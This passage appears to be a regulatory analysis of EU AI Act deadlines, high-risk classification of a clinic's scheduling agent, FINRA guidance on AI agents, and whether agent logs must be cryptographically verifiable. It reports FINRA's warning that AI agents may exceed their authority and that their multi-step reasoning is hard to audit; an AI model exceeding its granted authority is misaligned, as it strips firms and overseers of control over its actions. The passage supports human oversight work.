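These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Older accounts, including Zhang's, give the earlier date of 2 August 2026.

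The clinic's agent may not be high-risk. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, explains in its recitals that systems meant only for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience don't perform a safety function. An agent that arranges appointments seems to fit that description. An agent that decided which patients needed urgent care would need a separate assessment, since a system can also be high-risk because of its intended use.

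In the United States, the nearest equivalent guidance is for finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, published its annual oversight report on 9 December 2025. According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), it was the first of these reports to discuss the risks of AI agents. On its *GenAI* page, FINRA warns that agents may exceed their authority and that people may find their many-step reasoning hard to audit. It says firms "may wish to consider" how to track agents' actions, restrict what they can do and involve people in overseeing them. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompts and outputs and recording which version of a model the firm used. FINRA's existing rules on supervision and record-keeping continue to apply.

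The AI Act requires logs that make a system's operation traceable, and an ordinary database may be enough. Neither Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26(6) of the Act nor FINRA's guidance on AI agents requires a signature, a hash chain, an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof. If Zhang uses "verifiable" to mean cryptographically proven, it is an overstatement to call the lack of a "verifiable agent history" a "regulatory liability". TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* says that time-stamped entries from a policy engine can support compliance with Article 12, but that human oversight remains the organisation's responsibility.

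The technical standards for high-risk systems are late, and they could eventually recommend stronger protection for logs. Until then, a clinic that adopts cryptographic evidence would do so to convince patients, courts or business partners who have reasons not to trust its account.
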